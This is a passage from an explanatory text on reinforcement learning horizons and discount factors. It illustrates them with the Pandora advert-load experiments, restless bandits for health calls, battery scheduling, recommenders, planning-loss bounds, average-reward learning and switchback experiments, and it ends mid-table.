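Three months can be far too short for other products. Pandora, an American internet radio service, interrupts free listening with audio adverts. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned them to nine treatment groups of about 1.8 million each and a control group of 18 million, and kept everyone in the same group throughout. The groups had three, four or six advert breaks an hour, with an average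 of one, one and a half or two adverts per break.

Pandora could not find an advertiser for every slot, and the experiment changed adverts only in its mobile apps. The groups therefore heard between 2.7 and 5.0 adverts an hour instead of the planned 3 to 12. To estimate the effect, Goli and colleagues compared the groups' averages and ignored differences between individuals within a group, because those could have other causes.

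By the final month, each extra advert per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. About 40% of this loss came from people who no longer listened at all that month, 42% from people who listened on fewer days, and 18% from less listening on the days when people did tune in. The state here is something like a habit of turning to Pandora, so a measure such as the length of today's session would miss most of the loss.

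The full damage also took a long time to appear. In the first month or so, a 10% increase in adverts cut listening by about 0.2%. By the end of the experiment the reduction was 0.7%, so a short test would have found less than a third of the effect. The gap between the groups kept growing for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off. An agent that set each listener's adverts once a day would need an effective horizon of about a year, or a γ of about 0.997, to account for this. With γ at 0.99, a reward a year away has a weight of 0.03.

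The short-sighted choice could still be right despite a threefold underestimate of the harm. The group with the most adverts heard 38% more per hour than the control group and, in the final month, listened for 2.9% less time, so its members still heard roughly a third more adverts in total. A system that maximised the number of adverts played would therefore choose the heaviest load even with a horizon of several years. Whether that choice loses money depends on what advertisers pay for the extra slots and what a listener is worth to Pandora. The company's agreement with the researchers kept those figures out of the paper, so readers can't tell from it how the heaviest load affected profit.

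Extra adverts also pushed some people into paying for the ad-free version. Each additional advert per hour raised the share of subscribers at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points, which at $4.99 a month is worth about 0.7 cents per listener per month. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment that changed the number of adverts for more than seven million users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled in under six months, but listening took more than a year, so a six-month test of more adverts would show all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

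The researchers then used the results to decide who should hear more adverts and who should hear fewer. They calculated that this reallocation would raise subscription profits by 7% without lowering advertising profits. If Pandora gave everyone the same advert load, it would need over 22% more adverts to get as many subscribers. The reallocation would lower listeners' welfare by an estimated 2% on average. As at Google, the improvement comes from measuring long-run outcomes and using them as the target, which didn't require training an agent with a high γ.

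Several standard statistical methods overestimated the effect when Goli and colleagues applied them to logs from the control group alone. The methods gave losses in listening of between 3.5% and 11.5% per extra hourly advert, compared with 2.1% in the experiment. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advert, so someone who listens all day runs out of adverts to hear. Long listening therefore lowers the advert load, but in the logs the low load appears to cause the long listening. Extra adverts even appeared to reduce subscriptions. A far-sighted learner trained on such data would overestimate the future harm from adverts and show too few.

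### Which mothers to phone

In the advertising examples, a company could in principle treat each user separately. When there are too few phone calls to reach everyone, the decisions are linked, because calling one person means not calling another.

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of them stop listening. A call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but there are only enough workers to call a small fraction of the women each week. Each woman's state is whether she is currently listening, and it can change with or without a call. With 1,000 women there are 2 to the power 1,000 possible combinations of states, which is too many to solve the Bellman equation for the whole group.

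This kind of problem is called a restless bandit. Despite the name, each woman in it is a small MDP, because a call changes her later states. The options are "restless" because they change all the time, whereas in the Gittins problem from the previous section an option changes only when the agent tries it. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed splitting the problem up by imagining that the planner receives a payment for every woman it doesn't call. The Whittle index of a woman in her present state is the payment that would make calling and not calling her equally good. The planner works out each index separately and calls the women with the highest ones. This rule isn't always optimal, but under certain conditions it comes close when there are many people.

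In a simple case the index has a short formula. Let d be how much a call raises the chance that a woman who has stopped listening will listen next week. Let q be the chance that a woman who is listening carries on without a call, and p the chance that one who has stopped starts again by herself. Suppose that calls to women who are already listening do nothing, and that the reward is 1 if the woman listens in the week after the decision. Then

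Whittle index = d / (1 − γ(q − p))

The numerator is the gain next week. The denominator accounts for how long the gain lasts, since q − p measures how strongly listening now affects listening a week later. The table compares two invented women who have both stopped listening and both have p = 0.1.

| | Gain next week (d) | Chance of carrying on (q) | Index at γ = 0 | Index at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
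| Woman A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Woman B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.07 |

A planner that counts only next week's results calls A, who responds well but soon drops out again. When γ is above about 0.59, the planner calls B instead, because she is likely to keep listening once she has started.

Mate, Madaan and colleagues tested this approach with ARMMAN in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). They followed 23,003 women for seven weeks in three groups. In the first group, Whittle indices determined who got a call. In the second, health workers called women in rotation, and the third got no such calls. The first group had about 30% fewer drops in engagement than the comparison groups.

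This is good evidence that choosing whom to call matters, but weaker evidence about the value of looking ahead, because none of the groups used the rule that would pick woman A. Rotation ignores how women respond to calls, so a planner with γ = 0 might also have beaten it. Seven weeks is also too short to show whether the women who came back kept listening until the programme ended.

The method needs a model of how each person changes, and a two-state model is very rough. In *Adaptive User Journeys in Pharma E-Commerce with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández del Río, Leong and colleagues (2024) consider restless bandits suitable when long-term changes in people's states matter little or when a simple approximation captures them. They recommend modelling the full MDP for problems where short-term and long-term goals can conflict over many steps, such as choosing medical treatment for certain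 conditions.

### How far ahead a battery needs to look

A battery operator can make money by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The state is the battery's charge, which is much easier to observe than a listener's habits. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) simulated this trade to measure how profit depends on the planning horizon.

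The simulations use generated two-week series of hourly prices, some modelled on two Estonian electricity markets. The simulated operator plans a fixed number of hours ahead, carries out the first three hours of the plan, then gets a new forecast and plans again. It weights all hours inside this planning window equally and ignores later ones, whereas discounting by γ would reduce the weight of later hours gradually. The six batteries hold the same amount of energy but take between 1 and 24 hours to charge fully.

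Buying energy costs about 20% more than the market price, and charging wastes some of it. The fastest battery keeps 95% of the energy bought, so a purchase is profitable only if the price later rises by about 26%. The slowest battery, a stand-in for hydrogen storage, keeps 40%, so the price must triple. An operator who looked only one hour ahead would sell the charge already in the battery and never buy more at a positive price, and so miss nearly all the available profit.

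As the window gets longer, profit rises and then levels off. de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues call this point the effective planning horizon, which is different from the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), which depends only on the discount factor. The planning horizon was typically 5 to 8 hours for the one-hour battery, 7 to 12 for the two-hour battery and 16 to 24 for the four-hour battery. It is longer for slower batteries because they are still carrying out today's decision when tomorrow's prices take effect. A fast battery can finish a profitable cycle and start again within hours, so tomorrow evening's prices don't affect what it should do this morning.

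Those horizons show how much of the future is useful to know, but real operators have only forecasts, and the simulated forecasts were less accurate further into the future. The next table gives the highest-earning window in the most realistic version of the day-ahead market, where traders buy and sell power for the following day.

| Hours to charge fully | Almost perfect forecasts | Typical day-ahead errors | Errors ten times as large |
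|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 11 hours | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 | 26 hours | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| 8 | 28 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 24 | 28 hours | 15 hours | 6 hours |

With poor forecasts, even the slowest battery did best with a look-ahead window of six hours, because a longer window made the operator act on forecast prices that did not occur. For fast batteries with typical day-ahead forecast errors, an overlong window usually added computing time without reducing profit. But in one market with smaller price swings, a four-hour battery's profit fell by as much as 30% when the window was longer than the best length.

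The exact hours in the table deserve little weight, because many of the profit curves are nearly flat around their peak. In one case where the best window was 15 hours, a window of 9 or 10 would have earned almost as much. The simulation also gives no value to charge left in the battery at the end of the window, so a short-sighted operator makes the same mistake as the shop that treated its leftover stock as worthless. The simulated gain comes entirely from a longer window, but if the reward valued leftover charge at what it would probably sell for later, a shorter window might achieve some or all of that gain. de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues leave a related idea, learning how much charge the battery should hold at the end of each window, to future work.

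### Recommendations that count what happens after the click

Recommender systems often rank items by the chance that a user will click on them. SlateQ, a method that Ie, Jain and colleagues at Google published in 2019, ranks them by long-term value instead. The difficulty is that users see several items at once, and there are far too many possible sets of items to learn a Q-value for each. SlateQ assumes that the user picks at most one item and that only the picked item affects what happens later. The Q-value of a set is then an average over its items:

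Q(set) = sum over items of (chance that the user picks the item) × (Q-value of the item once picked)

In a live test on YouTube, SlateQ increased users' engagement compared with a system that ranked videos by immediate engagement. Both systems aimed at engagement, but SlateQ also counted later engagement, so the gain came from a higher γ. SlateQ's state is the user's interests and recent viewing, and its Q-values count both the present viewing and later ones. Suppose one video has a 30% chance of a click and a Q-value of 1, while another has a 20% chance and a Q-value of 2. Ranking by clicks favours the first, but the second has the higher expected value, 0.4 against 0.3.

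*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a Spotify system that instead ranks podcasts by its estimate of how much listening a recommendation will lead to over the following months, since a listener who likes a new podcast may keep coming back to it. In live tests, this led to substantially more long-term listening than ranking by short-term measures. A recommendation changes the listener's relationship with a particular show, which is the state in this problem, and the gain came from including the later listening in the reward.

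A short-term measure can also make a recommender look better than it is. Fernández del Río and colleagues tested product recommendations in SwipeRx, an app through which pharmacies in Southeast Asia order medicines. They looked for pairs of products that pharmacies often buy together. When a pharmacy regularly ordered only one of a pair, they recommended the other. The average order became significantly larger. Their bandit methods assume that an order today doesn't affect later situations, but a pharmacy that stocks up today may order less next month. The designers intended to reach pharmacies that were buying the missing product from another supplier, and in that case the extra sales could continue. Telling the two cases apart requires data on repeated orders from the same pharmacies, not just order size.

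## What looking further ahead costs the learner

In the battery simulations, operators with poor forecasts earned more when they planned only a few hours ahead. Agents that learn from limited data face a similar problem because their estimates of the environment contain errors, which affect their choices more when the horizon is longer. A designer may therefore do better by training with a lower discount factor than the one used for evaluation, even when later rewards matter a lot.

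### A bound with two terms

Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the planning loss, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. Their agent knows the rewards, has tried every action in every state n times, and estimates the chance of each next state from those samples. It then plans with a training discount γ as if its estimates were correct. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with high probability

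planning loss ≤ R · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + 2R · u / (1 − γ)²

The first term, the bias, is the loss from planning with a lower discount even if the model is perfect. It equals R times the bias factor, which is the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) and 1/(1−γ). With an evaluation discount of 0.99, the bias factor is 100 − 10 = 90 at γ = 0.9 and 100 − 50 = 50 at γ = 0.98.

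The second term is the estimation error, and u measures how inaccurate the model is. Suppose the model assigns 1% of the next state's probability to the wrong states. A state can be worth up to R/(1−γ), so this error at one step can change the estimated return by 1% of that amount. Similar errors can occur at every later step, and over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps they can add up to 1% of R/(1−γ)². As γ rises from 0.9 to 0.98, the factor 1/(1−γ)² rises from 100 to 2,500. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the agent can both overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

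The size of u depends on the data and on the number of policies the agent is choosing between:

u = √[ log(2 · states · actions · policies / δ) / 2n ]

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, and "policies" is the number of candidate policies, which rises with γ as described earlier. So u also rises with γ, but only a little, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. The table leaves out this increase and shows the whole bound, in multiples of R, for two values of u.

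| Training γ | Bias factor | Error factor | Bound if u = 0.01 | Bound if u = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 100 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 625 | 87.5 | 78.1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2,500 | 100.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 10,000 | 200.0 | 50.0 |

The bound is lowest at γ = 0.96 with the less accurate model and at the full evaluation discount with the more accurate one. In general, the best effective horizon is 1/(4u), provided this does not exceed the evaluation horizon. Since u is proportional to 1/√n, the agent needs four times as much data to double its best horizon.

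The bound is very loose. It guarantees a loss of at most 87.5R, but no policy can lose more than 100R here anyway. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calculated the bound for random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. The bound was lowest at the full discount of 0.99 only when the agent had more than 900,000 samples of each action in each state. Even u = 0.01 takes about 56,000 samples. The formula explains why an intermediate γ can be best, but a designer can't sensibly use it to pick one.

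### Lower discounts with realistic amounts of data

The advantage of a lower γ is easier to see in experiments with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 runs of 10 steps each. With 5 runs, the agent saw each action in each state two or three times on average. The evaluation discount was 0.99, but the best training discount, averaged over the problems, stayed below about 0.65. It rose as the agent got more data, both on average and in almost every problem.

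These random problems probably favour short horizons. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so its effect on the agent's situation fades within a few steps. In the pond, where a fleet can lose all future catches at once, a γ of 0.65 would be disastrous no matter how little data the fleet had.

As γ rose, the chosen policy's score kept improving in the agent's own estimated model, but in the true environment it first improved and then got worse. The same pattern appears in other kinds of machine learning as overfitting, where a flexible model fits the noise in its training data and then does badly on new data. Lowering γ therefore acts as a regulariser, a restriction on the learner that reduces overfitting.

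It does so gradually, which makes γ a practical setting to adjust. Arumugam and colleagues fixed the rewards, drew random transition probabilities over and over, and counted how many different policies came out as optimal. The count grew smoothly from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. (The minimum of 256 quoted earlier is larger because it allows any transition probabilities, including very contrived ones.)

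A designer can also regularise without shortening the horizon. Arumugam and colleagues kept the full discount but planned as if the agent would sometimes act at random. This lowers the estimated value of plans that work only if the agent takes exactly the right action at every step, which are the plans most likely to depend on errors in the model. The results closely resembled those from lowering γ. An intermediate amount of assumed randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the model improved. If later rewards are important and data are scarce, this may be better than making the agent ignore them.

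Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose γ from the data. They split the data into three parts. For each candidate γ, they planned with a model built from two parts and scored the resulting policy at the evaluation discount in a model built from the third, holding out each part in turn. No single fixed γ was best at every amount of data, but the loss from cross-validation was always close to that of the best fixed γ for that amount. However, a model built from few samples makes the environment look more predictable than it is, so a myopic policy can score better than it should.

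Data from similar tasks can help an agent plan further ahead. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that faces a series of related tasks with only a few samples from each. The agent combines those samples with the average of what it saw in earlier tasks. The more tasks it has seen, and the more alike they are, the more accurate its model becomes and the further ahead it can usefully plan. In a test with 10 states, mixing accurate prior knowledge into the model reduced the loss and raised the best γ. This is another reason to pool many users' records, though the earlier warning about people who differ from the average still applies.

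Limited computing time has a similar effect to limited data. Jiang and colleagues gave a planner a perfect simulator but limited how many futures it could simulate before each decision. With 5,000 simulated futures, a shallow search earned more reward than a deep one. The best depth increased as they raised the limit to 20,000 and then 100,000.

### How much influence is too little to matter

The bias term above is a worst case that ignores how much the agent's actions affect its environment. In a bandit the true bias is 0 for every γ, but the formula still gives 99 at γ = 0. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) derives bounds that account for such features of the environment, for agents with perfect models.

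One of these bounds uses two quantities. The first, α, is the largest share of next-state probability that the agent can shift by choosing a different action. If α is 1%, changing the action changes the next state at most 1% of the time. The second, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is optimal at the training discount. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate the bound as

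bias ≤ α · κ · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1 − α))]

They set γ_eval to the Blackwell discount factor, but the table uses 0.99 to match the earlier example. The table shows the bound in multiples of R, with κ at its largest possible value.

| Largest shift in next-state probability (α) | Bound at γ = 0 | Bound at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 90 |
| 10% | 91 | 83 |
| 1% | 50 | 45 |
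| 0.1% | 9 | 8 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

When the agent's influence α is 0, the problem is a contextual bandit and a myopic learner loses nothing. When α is 100%, the earlier bias factors apply. Reducing α from 100% to 10% barely lowers the bound, because small effects accumulate. After k steps, two policies can differ by up to 1 − (1−α)ᵏ in the probabilities of the states they reach. With α at 1%, this difference can reach 63% after 100 steps. For an evaluation horizon of 100 steps, an action's influence is therefore small enough to ignore only if α is well below 1%.

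α can be large even when a learner with a low γ loses little reward. In the Twitter system, sending a notification always changes the streak and not sending never does, so α is 100% however little the streak matters to users. κ is more informative here. If every state offers the same best immediate reward, κ is 0 at γ = 0, and a myopic learner is optimal because it gets the highest possible reward at every step.

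Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by counting only the states in which the shorter horizon leads to a different action. They also show that part of the estimation error shrinks when actions have little influence, because a wrong choice then has little effect on which states the agent reaches. Errors in estimating the immediate rewards remain. A designer with little data and a weakly responsive environment therefore has two reasons to use a low γ.

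### When the agent can't see the whole state

Most real agents observe only part of the state. A phone app, for example, has no record of whether its user is tired. Lefebvre and Durand argue that this partial observability is another reason to consider a shorter horizon.

They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1. The fewer states the agent could tell apart, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be. A low γ also lost less value, and even at γ = 0 the average bias was at most a few per cent of the best achievable value. With all the states merged into one, γ made no difference.

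This result depends on the assumption that the hidden states merged into one observation are equally likely, whatever the agent has done before. A fleet that can't measure its fish stock would then treat a full pond and an empty one as equally likely, even just after catching every fish. Its actions would seem to have no lasting effect, but the pond would still be empty. Partial observability can therefore make later harm harder for an agent to learn about without reducing the harm.

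A second experiment avoided this problem by training agents in the actual environment. The task was CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it and earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Lefebvre and Durand trained ten agents at each of five discount factors from 0 to 0.98, with three levels of sensor noise. A discount factor of 0.98 was best without noise, but a lower one could do better with moderate noise, and none worked with heavy noise. This is better evidence that noisy observations can favour a shorter horizon, but it comes from one simple task with one learning algorithm.

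### Errors in imagined futures

Many recent agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, and use it to try out plans before acting. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can grow at every step.

*HaM-World* (2026) gives an example with simulated robots. Its agent searches for a good sequence of actions, carries out the first, and then plans again. When the task was to make a two-legged cheetah run, the model's prediction error rose from 1.21 after three steps to 2.74 after seven. On three of the four main tasks, planning beyond about 6 to 14 steps reduced the reward. The longer plans also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long to compute.

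The number of planning steps here is separate from γ. At the end of each imagined sequence, the agent adds an estimate of the value of the state it would reach, which covers later rewards. A six-step planner can therefore still be far-sighted, because it uses its model for the next six steps and learned values for the rest. If the world model is accurate for only a few steps, a designer can shorten the plan and keep γ high, provided that the value estimates are good.

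### Long horizons that help and hurt in the same task

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, tested γ in a task where the best possible policy is known. The agent controls a genetic algorithm, which searches for a hidden string of bits by repeatedly changing and recombining candidate solutions. At each step the agent chooses how many new candidates to create. Its reward is the improvement in the number of correct bits minus the number of candidates evaluated.

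A good policy derived from theory takes about 67 steps for a 50-bit string and 150 for a 100-bit string. A discount factor γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is long enough for the 50-bit search but not the 100-bit one. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this limited horizon was why their learner, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, did worse on longer strings.

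The experiments also included a modified reward, which subtracts a constant at every step. This encourages exploration by making actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't. The next table gives results for 300 bits. The cost is the number of candidates evaluated per bit by the best policy found. The learning score is lower when the agent finds good policies sooner and more steadily.

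| γ | Original reward: cost | Original reward: learning score | Shifted reward: cost | Shifted reward: learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 6.53 | 7.26 | 6.31 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 6.51 | 5.99 | 3.29 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.12 | 6.19 | 6.11 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 4.46 | 6.37 | 6.61 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 4.33 | 6.28 | 6.68 |

The lowest cost any policy can achieve is 5.75. With the original reward, a γ of 1 came close to that and also gave the best learning score. With the shifted reward, a γ of 0.99 was best on both measures, and higher values made learning much worse.

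Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between covering a long horizon and learning stably. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the higher values of γ hurt learning only with the shifted reward. A likely reason is that subtracting a constant b from the reward at every step lowers the Q-values by about b/(1−γ) if the task goes on long enough, which is 100b at γ = 0.99 and up to 5,000b at γ = 0.9998. A shift that suits one γ can be far too large for another, so a designer who changes γ may also have to adjust the reward.

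Nguyen and colleagues report that undiscounted learning worked with Q-learning but ran into problems of high variance with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly according to how well its actions turned out. An undiscounted return adds up the random variation in every later reward, which makes it harder to tell whether any single action helped.

### Maximising the average reward

If an agent runs indefinitely, the designer can drop γ and maximise the average reward per step:

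ρ = the limit of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}] / T as T grows

A fleet that catches 5 tonnes in every period has a long-run average of 5, while one that catches 100 tonnes once and nothing afterwards has an average of 0. The average-reward criterion therefore ranks the sustained catch higher, and the designer doesn't need to know that the threshold for γ is 0.952.

The agent still has to compare individual actions. It can't add up all later rewards, because the sum would usually be infinite, so it adds up how far each reward is above or below the average:

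Q(s, a) = E[ r − ρ + max Q(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation with γ set to 1 and ρ subtracted at each step. R-learning, which Anton Schwartz published in 1993, estimates the Q-values and ρ together from experience.

Subtracting the average also removes a numerical difficulty that arises when γ is close to 1. Suppose a fleet with γ = 0.999 follows the sustainable policy. A pond with 105 tonnes of fish is worth 5,000 tonnes of future catch, and a pond with 100 tonnes is worth 4,995 because the fleet has to wait one period. The learner has to detect a 0.1% difference between two large numbers, each made up mostly of the average catch of 5 tonnes multiplied by the horizon of 1,000 periods. Average-reward values remove this large constant and keep the 5-tonne difference between the ponds.

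Temporary losses don't change the long-run average reward. A fleet that wastes its first thousand periods and then catches 5 tonnes in every period has the same long-run average as one that catches 5 tonnes from the start. To choose between them, the designer needs a second criterion, such as the total amount by which rewards exceed or fall short of that average.

Irreversible actions add to the difficulty. The equation above uses a single ρ for every state, which works only if the best long-run average is the same wherever the agent starts. It isn't the same in the pond, where the best average is 5 tonnes starting with fish and 0 starting without. Theorists handle such cases by giving each state its own average, which complicates the equations. The learner also needs experience of both situations, and if it empties the pond while exploring, someone has to restock the pond before learning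 can continue.

Learning can also be less stable. When γ is below 1, each round of exact Bellman updates multiplies the largest error in the Q-values by at most γ, so repeated updates are guaranteed to converge. Average-reward updates have no such general guarantee, and proofs that they converge need extra assumptions about how the states connect. Algorithms also need some way to stop the Q-values drifting, because adding the same constant to all of them still satisfies the average-reward Bellman equation.

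An average-reward learner still needs enough data to estimate how long the effects of its actions last. If those effects fade within ten steps, it may need little more data than a discounted learner with a short horizon. If they last for thousands of steps, it faces much the same estimation problem as a learner with γ close to 1, and it has no γ that the designer could lower to make the problem easier.

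## Testing whether actions affect later states

An agent needs to look ahead only if its actions change later states and those changes are worth more than the immediate reward at stake. The simplest way to test whether actions change later states is to have the agent choose actions at random for a while, then compare which states followed each action when the agent started from the same state. If the next states differ between actions by more than chance would explain, the problem is an MDP.

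### Why the actions have to be random

Suppose an app sends health messages, and half of its users' days are busy and half are free. Users open the app 60% of the time on the day after a free day and 20% of the time after a busy one, whether or not they got a message. The app sends messages mostly when people have time for them, on 80% of free days and 20% of busy days. In its logs, users open the app 52% of the time on the day after a message and 28% of the time after a day without one. Messages therefore seem to nearly double later use, although they have no effect. If the app had tossed a coin each day to decide whether to send a message, both figures would be 40%.

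A designer could avoid the error by comparing free days only with other free days, but only if the log records which days were free. Logs without random assignment led to a similar problem in the Pandora study. Choosing actions at random removes the problem even when nobody knows the hidden cause.

The first HeartSteps study followed this approach. It ran for 42 days with 37 sedentary adults, and five times a day the phone sent or withheld a walking suggestion at random. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) gives the probability of sending one as 30%. Suggestions had less effect on walking the longer someone had been in the study. People who had recently received many suggestions also appeared to respond less to the next one and walk less afterwards. The data would have been much harder to interpret if the app had always sent suggestions at promising moments.

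Detecting small effects takes a lot of data. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16p(1−p)/d² independent observations of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two proportions near p. With p at 40%, that is 96 observations for a difference of 20 percentage points, about 1,500 for 5 points and 38,400 for 1 point. The first HeartSteps study had 7,770 decision times, and they weren't independent because they came from only 37 people. As shown earlier, even a 1% shift in the next state can matter over a horizon of 100 steps, so a test that finds no effect doesn't prove that a myopic learner is safe.

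The comparison also misses effects on anything the state leaves out. A message may irritate someone without changing what the app records that day, and then reduce their walking a week later. The designer should therefore compare later rewards as well as next states. This is harder, because a week's walking varies for many reasons and the person will have received other messages in the meantime.

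### Switching everyone back and forth

Sometimes giving different people different treatments produces a misleading comparison. If a ride-hailing company offers a bonus to half the drivers in a city, those drivers may take passengers from the other half, which would make the comparison exaggerate the benefit. In a switchback experiment, the company switches the whole city between the bonus and normal pay at random times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) calls this one of the most prevalent experimental designs in the technology sector.

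The difficulty is the carry-over effect, which is the influence of a treatment on outcomes after it has ended. A standard model adds up the effects of present and past treatments:

outcome today = baseline + δ₀ · (treated today) + δ₁ · (treated yesterday) + δ₂ · (treated two days ago) + …

Each "treated" term is 1 or 0. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) uses this model to test experimental designs by adding known direct and carry-over effects to real sales data.

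Suppose that a shop's promotion brings in 10 extra orders on the day, but that many of these customers would have bought something soon anyway. Orders therefore fall by 8 the next day and by 4 the day after. If the shop starts a promotion after a long period without one and keeps it going, the effect on daily orders is:

| Day of the promotion | Effect on that day's orders |
|---|---|
| 1 | +10 |
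| 2 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| 3 and later | 10 − 8 − 4 = −2 |

If the shop tossed a coin every day to decide whether to run the promotion, and compared promotion days with other days, it would find an average gain of 10 orders. This gain is the immediate reward, so a learner with γ = 0 would run the promotion every day and lose 2 orders a day. When the later losses are included, one day's promotion is worth 10 − 8γ − 4γ² orders, which is negative when γ is above about 0.87.

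*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) calls the quantity in the table the cumulative effect. As the treatment continues, this effect approaches the difference between always treating and never treating. Here the effect settles on the third day, so the carry-over lasts two days. To estimate the long-run effect, the shop has to use blocks of several days and discard the first two days of each block. This includes blocks without a promotion, because orders stay low for two days after a promotion ends.

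Long blocks reduce the number of random assignments. If the company switches once a day, four weeks of hourly data contain 672 observations but only 28 random assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that a test's chance of detecting a real effect depends on block length and the number of discarded periods, so the number of observations alone can be misleading. Its main test reshuffles the treatments among suitable blocks and recalculates the result for each arrangement to check whether the observed difference is unusually large. The test is valid only if the designer has assumed the right carry-over length and people don't react to treatments in advance, for example by delaying purchases until an expected promotion. The paper includes separate tests for carry-over and anticipation.

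Bojinov and colleagues show how to estimate the carry-over length from data and analyse what happens when the designer assumes the wrong length. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* instead uses the results of earlier experiments to simulate possible designs and choose among them. In its comparison, balancing the treatments across regular cycles in demand helped most, choosing a good average time between switches helped moderately, and fine-tuning the exact switching times helped only a little.

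Switchbacks suit effects that fade within hours or days. When an effect takes a year to build up, as it did at Pandora, each block would have to last for years, so it is better to keep people in fixed groups.

### A learner that tests while it acts

The methods above need an experiment before the designer chooses a learner. Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an algorithm, BHT-RL, that makes the choice as it goes along. It contains an ordinary bandit learner and an ordinary MDP learner, and it maintains a probability that the environment is a bandit. Experience comes in episodes of fixed length, and the algorithm works as follows:

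1. Before the first episode, the designer sets the probability that the environment is a bandit. Zhang and colleagues used 50%.
2. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one of the two learners at random, using the current probability. If the probability is 70%, the bandit learner has a 70% chance of controlling the whole episode.
3. After the episode, both learners update on the new data, whichever of them was in control.
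4. The algorithm recalculates the probability from all the transitions so far and returns to step 2.

Step 4 compares two explanations of the data. If the environment is a bandit, each state has one set of next-state probabilities that applies to every action. If it is an MDP, each action in each state has its own set. The algorithm calculates how likely the observed transitions are under each explanation, averaged over all the values that the unknown probabilities could have. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the Bayes factor:

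K = P(data | MDP) / P(data | bandit)

If a bandit has a starting probability of 50%, its probability after seeing the data is 1/(1+K), where K is the likelihood of the data under an MDP divided by its likelihood under a bandit. An MDP can fit any data at least as well as a bandit can, but it has more unknown probabilities, and averaging over them lowers its likelihood when the extra flexibility isn't needed.

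The table applies this calculation to an invented example with one state, two actions and two possible next states, "engaged" and "disengaged". The algorithm initially treats every value of the unknown probabilities as equally likely.

| Engaged after a message | Engaged after no message | Probability of a bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 66% |
| 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 31% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 85% |
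| 52 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 83% |
| 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | below 0.0001% |

The algorithm quickly detects a large effect, but in the fourth row the probability of the bandit explanation rises even though the rates differ by 4 points. With 520 and 480 out of 1,000, that probability would still be about 78%. This is reasonable when a small effect reduces reward only slightly. But if the small effect is a slightly higher chance of losing a user for good, the algorithm may act myopically for a long time before detecting it.

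Zhang and colleagues tested BHT-RL in two simulated environments. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states in a row, the agent has to keep swimming right, against the current, to reach a large reward. The other environment simulates an app that sends walking suggestions. When a user is engaged and has already met their step goal, a message raises the immediate reward by about 0.25 but also raises the chance that the user is disengaged at the next decision from 10% to 30%. Based on the paper's figures, this lowers the expected reward at the next decision by more than 0.3, so the myopic choice to send the message is wrong.

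Each environment also had a bandit version. Zhang and colleagues measured regret, the total reward that a learner loses compared with the best policy, and averaged it over 100 runs. The ordering was the same in both environments:

| Version | Pure bandit learner | Pure MDP learner | BHT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions don't affect the next state | Low regret | Higher regret | Lower than the MDP learner, and close to the bandit learner |
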